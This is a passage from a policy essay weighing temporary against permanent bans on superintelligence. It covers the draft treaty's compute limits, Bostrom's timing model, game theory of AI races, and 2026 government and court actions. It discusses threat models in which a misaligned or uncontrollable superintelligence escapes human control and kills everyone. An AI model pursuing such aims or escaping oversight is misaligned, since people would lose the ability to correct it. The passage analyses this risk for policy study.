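Deterrence fails more of the tests, but that doesn't prove governments should abandon it at once, because a bad interim arrangement may still be better than a sudden exit. The tests do show where to start. Governments could set numerical limits with dates, which would make the condition more concrete, and take weapons off high alert, which would make mistakes less dangerous.

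Solar geoengineering would be by far the most expensive temporary arrangement to end. Lowering the temperature by 0.5°C through carbon removal instead would mean taking roughly 1,100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air. At $100 a tonne, an optimistic price, that would cost $110 trillion, or more than $1 trillion a year for a century. A government that started cooling the planet without setting aside this money would be relying on later taxpayers to provide it.

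But it is also the only one of the three that nobody has started, so governments could still insist that it pass the tests first. They could also limit how much warming anyone may mask. With a cap of 0.2°C, a sudden stop would cause about a decade's worth of warming at the rate assumed above, which would be unpleasant but not catastrophic. But a cap that low would give up most of the cooling that makes the technology attractive, and a government would want to raise the cap during a deadly heatwave.

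## Should superintelligence be banned for good, or only until it is safe?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at almost every kind of thinking. As with mirror bacteria, nobody has built it, and a mistake could kill everyone. But its benefits could be closer to those of settling the galaxy, so giving it up could mean losing a lot. A ban would also take constant work to maintain, because the knowledge and equipment for breaking it keep improving.

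The main fear is about alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend. A modern AI's behaviour comes from training that adjusts billions of numbers, rather than from instructions engineers write line by line. Nobody understands those numbers well enough to predict how the system will act in every new situation. If a system that can outthink people turns out to have the wrong aims, people may not get another chance to build one with the right aims.

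### Bans that would end

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last at least until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. More than 71,000 people have signed. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, as a signatory, so support crosses political lines.

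This is a conditional prohibition, but both conditions are vague. The statement gives no measure of consensus and names nobody to judge it, so it would fail the first two tests for an interim arrangement. The second condition also makes it more than a safety rule, because voters could keep the ban on a machine that every expert considered safe, perhaps out of fear for their jobs. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi reports that the institute's own polling found that 64% of Americans agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo.

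A month later Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, worked out how such a ban could operate. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those that use more than 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so developers would have to stop training at a scale they had already reached. People could keep using existing models.

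Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips at a monitored site. The treaty would also forbid research that makes general AI more capable, since better methods could make up for the limits on computing power.

Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last decades if necessary. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they favor preparing for a longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is and leaders can still end the halt early. They also want time to deal with misuse, mass unemployment and concentration of power, which alignment would not solve. Some AI companies hope to shorten the wait by using AI to do alignment research. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may not be able to solve the problem and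 more capable ones may not be trustworthy.

They suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems, scientists agree that the methods work, controls on misuse are strong, and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed carefully. The first condition may be hard to meet during a halt. Researchers can test a method on the systems they have, but the doubts are about far more capable systems, which the treaty forbids. The monitored project could partly address this by increasing capability in small steps and testing the methods at each one.

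### Bans with no stated end

Hardly anyone demands a ban on superintelligence that could never be lifted. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. The post quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* gives no condition for ending the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with help from genetically engineered geniuses.

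However, one argument for a lasting limit comes from the industry. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, they wrote that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding". If they are right, a ban that ended as soon as engineers solved alignment would end too early. But a limit set relative to people could rise if people became more capable.

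A complete and permanent ban is harder to defend. Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of destroying the future, and that never building it would lose half the future's value. By the earlier rule for mistaken bans, a ban is worth having only if later people have more than a 60% chance of lifting it once they can build superintelligence safely. Someone who expects a nearly ideal future without superintelligence could accept a permanent ban, because the loss would be small.

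### One month at a time

MacAskill would start much smaller. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, he imagines the leading country pausing frontier AI development for one month as AI begins to speed up its own improvement. If the month isn't enough, officials could add another, and later several at once. The country might manage this alone without losing its lead. Officials would decide on each extension using the latest facts and advice from better AI than anyone has now.

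A commenter pointed out that people who want faster progress would see the plan as a slippery slope to an indefinite halt. Explaining it openly could therefore make it harder to win support even for the first month, though the commenter did not want to hide the plan.

Whether a temporary pause drags on for years depends on how likely each renewal is. If each monthly extension has a 95% chance of approval, the pause lasts 20 months on average and has about a 5% chance of reaching five years. If the chance is 99.5%, the pause is more likely than not to last ten years. Opponents should therefore worry less about the length of the first pause than about who can extend it, because a pause that lapses without a fresh vote is much easier to end than one its administrators can renew.

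Anthropic is already trying something similar on a small scale. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller experiments are continuing, and that Anthropic will extend the delay in January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security. Amodei also wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones.

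| Proposal | What would end it | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Scientific consensus and public support | Not specified |
| Draft treaty | A record of success in alignment, controls on misuse and a monitored project | A council that starts with the United States and China |
| Ansari's ban | No stated condition | Congress, if it passed the ban as a law |
| MacAskill's pause | A decision not to extend it | The leading country |
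| Anthropic's delay | Enough progress on safety and security | Anthropic |

### Bostrom's case for going ahead

The fullest argument against a long halt is Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence, which considers only people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, they would die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries do, and could expect about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it is better for them than never launching it when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so they should accept any risk below about 97%. If it added only 20 years to their average of 40, they should still accept a risk of up to 33%.

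People can also wait while safety research reduces the risk. This table gives Bostrom's best delays for several starting risks.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In Bostrom's model, it is best to wait longest before launching superintelligence when the starting risk is high and safety improves fairly slowly. Quick improvement shortens the wait, and if safety hardly improves, people die while they wait and gain little from the delay. Never launching is best only when the risk is extremely high and safety research makes almost no difference.

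The results come from a simple rule. Let m be the yearly chance of dying before the launch, n the yearly chance after a successful one, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. People should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m − n)/(m + r).

With m = 1/40, n = 1/1,400 and a risk that falls by 10% a year (r ≈ 0.105), the model implies that the best time to launch superintelligence is when the chance that it kills everyone has fallen to about 19%.

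Some of the optimal delays depend heavily on the assumptions. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If people discount later years of life by 3% a year, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching at once is best again.

Bostrom then divides the wait into stages. Before anyone has AGI, safety researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test it directly, so he expects rapid progress for a few months, good progress for another year or so, and then much slower progress. In one version of his model, AGI is ready today, and the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70%, then 25%, then 5% and finally 2%. The best pause is about 16 months if the starting risk is 20% or 50%, and just over six years if it is 80%. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means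 moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to pause before deploying it fully.

Scher and colleagues want to stop before that stage. Once a dangerous system exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, and a system that can do AI research might find ways around limits on hardware. Bostrom's timing is better if most safety progress requires the dangerous system, but the extra progress comes too late if nobody can reliably contain the system while studying it.

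### Whose deaths count?

Bostrom arrives at short delays partly by assuming that 2.5% of people die each year, which gives them an average of 40 more years to live. But he also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is only about 0.76% of the world's population a year. Most people are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now, so far fewer would die during a short delay than his model implies.

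Counting future generations makes an even bigger difference. Suppose the goal is for humanity to survive to use superintelligence safely, and other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. The same rule then applies, with m = 0.1% and n = 0. The table assumes a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year.

| Who counts | Yearly loss while waiting | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
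| People alive today, in Bostrom's model | 2.5% die | 8 months | 19% |
| People alive today, at the actual death rate | 0.76% die | About 11 years | 6% |
| Everyone who might ever live | 0.1% chance of extinction | About 29 years | 0.9% |

The 11 years should be somewhat shorter, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. Even the third row doesn't support a permanent ban, because the risk keeps falling. Such a ban would make sense only if safety research stalled while the risk was still high, and if people could expect a long and good future without superintelligence.

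Bostrom has said that he would not call the interests of existing people the right standard all things considered. His paper works out what follows from one moral view and leaves the effect on future generations for later work. This does not reassure Haggstrom, who in *Full speed ahead* calls arguments for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. By Bostrom's first calculation, a man of that age should accept even more risk than average because he has fewer years to lose, but only if he values a very long life as much as Bostrom assumes.

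Bostrom accepts that a treatment for ageing developed without superintelligence would justify a much longer wait, perhaps 50 years, but he does not estimate how likely such a treatment is. People who want a long halt therefore have a good reason to fund research on ageing, since a treatment would reduce the harm a halt does to the old and the sick.

### Would rivals stop too?

If only one country stops, another may build superintelligence first. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, responded to the Future of Life Institute's statement by arguing that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. Scher and colleagues partly agree. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

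Bostrom adds that the easiest pauses to end are also the shortest. If the leading developer stops alone, its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A worldwide ban with strict inspections could last much longer, but nobody could continue development elsewhere and show that the ban was a mistake.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to examine when states would stop racing out of self-interest. Two states each choose whether to race or pause. A state that pauses develops superintelligence with no risk of losing control. A state that races improves its chance of winning, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control and both states suffer. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, so W is the advantage of winning. C is the harm to each state from a loss of control. The model also includes how far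 the leader is ahead in capability and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

Depending on these numbers, the states end up in one of four situations:

- Both pause, whatever the other does.
- Both race, even though they might prefer a joint pause.
- Each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same.
- The leader pauses, but the state that is behind races to overtake it.

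For two equally capable states, the formulas in the paper give these thresholds for C.

| Advantage of winning (W) | Uncertainty | A joint pause can hold if C is above | Each pauses even if the other races if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the winner takes everything) | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, a state races if it thinks losing control would be only as bad as winning would be good (C = 1). It pauses if it thinks losing control would be five times as bad and it trusts its rival, and at ten times as bad it pauses even without that trust. Human extinction would presumably be more than ten times as bad as winning would be good. If the model is right, governments probably race because they doubt the danger, and better evidence could change their choice.

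Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing. They cite the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. This is only indirect evidence about C, since a government can pay for a safety institute and still take part in the AI race.

The moratorium in the model is also temporary. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk. Under a permanent ban, nobody would ever build it. If each state values that world at 0.2, and a state that broke the ban would be certain to win, then breaking it would be worth 0.85 − 0.15C, and the ban would hold only if C were above 4.3. By comparison, two equal states in the table's first row could hold a joint pause with C at 1.6. States are more likely to keep a ban if they expect to share in the benefits when it ends.

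The paper lists other limits of its model. The game has one round and two players, and a state cannot choose to continue with more caution. The model also leaves out the elections and pressure from companies that real governments face. It doesn't cover cheating either, which matters most for an actual treaty, because a state that would pause if its rival did the same still needs some way to check that the rival has paused.

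### What governments and courts have done

The politics changed quickly in the autumn of 2026, but no government adopted a halt. On 12 September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Later that month, the United States and China agreed to hold what Washington calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue. Its first meeting was due by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The dialogue's name is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.

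Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the talks to produce a way to report dangerous incidents, such as an AI cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital, rather than rules for the whole technology. One former American official thought the September summit had already achieved about as much as relations between the two countries allow.

Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither government put this in a written statement. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement, the Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Days earlier, the US had tightened China's access to advanced chips. Xi told Trump that the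 two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump said in Shenzhen the same week that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

On 12 November four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing or deploying new models. They argue that doing so breaks California's law against unfair business practices (Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). In a press release printed by the Orlando Advocate, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, one of the plaintiffs' leaders asked for a freeze "until the technology is under control" and Americans have a say in its future. These demands are close to the two conditions in the 2025 statement.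 Even a complete victory would bind only five companies, and their foreign competitors could continue.

Other plaintiffs want less. In September Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the court has not yet ruled. Eight other states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

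New American AI laws have become more likely, because the Democrats won control of Congress in November and many of them want to regulate AI. Amodei has asked for a law that would let the government halt development of any model too powerful to contain easily. Such a law would not decide in advance how long a halt should last.

### Does a long halt solve the problem or pass it on?

A limit on computing power gets weaker every year. In the past, better methods have cut the computing needed for a given level of AI performance by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, after five years a developer could match a model at the draft treaty's upper limit with 1/243 of the computing, which is less than the amount that requires approval under the treaty. In under three years, a single chip could do what now takes 16. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse add in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025)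 that improvements made after the main training have brought a further threefold gain each year. Chips are also getting cheaper. If this continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

This is why they want to restrict research. If a ban slowed the improvement in methods to 20% a year, the computing developers need would fall by a factor of 2.5 after five years and about 240 after 30. The limit on computing would last for decades, but not forever. A single discovery could shorten that time, since the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

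Watching researchers is harder than watching data centres. Scher and colleagues hope it can be done because perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. But the small number of skilled people will matter less if AI systems can do the research themselves. Amodei's proposed waiting period is partly a response to the danger that AI will start to improve itself.

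Whether later people inherit a smaller problem depends on whether safety improves faster than enforcement decays. Suppose the coalition could build superintelligence now with a risk p of disaster, and that another year of research would cut this risk by a fraction r. Suppose too that there is a chance k each year that a secret project gets there first, with a higher risk q. Leaving aside the benefits lost by waiting, another year reduces the total risk if

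k < rp/(q − (1 − r)p).

With p at 20%, r at 10% and q at 50%, the halt is worth continuing if k is below about 6%. Once research has reduced p to 5%, k has to be below about 1%. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, k has to be below 0.7% from the start. A halt can therefore be right for some years and then become a mistake because research has gone well or enforcement has weakened. Scher and colleagues similarly write that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

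If a ban stops companies from training large models but lets research and chip production continue, lifting it could cause a sudden jump in capability, much as stopping solar geoengineering would cause a jump in temperature. Bostrom warns that this could be more dangerous than steady progress, because society would have had no practice with the systems in between. Also banning research, or raising the limits in stages, would make the jump smaller.

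A temporary halt might also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Even without procrastination, each generation of leaders might be healthy and middle-aged, and could gain from waiting a few more decades. By then another group would be in charge, with the same reasons for delay. A halt meant to help reach superintelligence safely would have become a permanent ban without anyone choosing one. Bostrom thinks competition would normally prevent this, but a single international authority would have no competitors.

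A halt can still help people who come later. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that faster technological progress doesn't speed up human thought or political institutions, which would need time to decide questions such as who controls superintelligence and what rights digital minds should have. Some agreements are also easier to reach early. Countries might promise to share power and resources while none of them knows who will win, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards.

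So a halt is more likely to help if governments use the time to fund alignment research and work on those agreements, and if researchers can learn enough from systems that are safe to study. It is most likely to leave the problem for later if governments treat the ban as the solution. A permanent ban makes that easier because it gives people less reason to learn how to build superintelligence safely. But even a small yearly chance that someone breaks the ban would add up over time, and that research might then be people's only protection.
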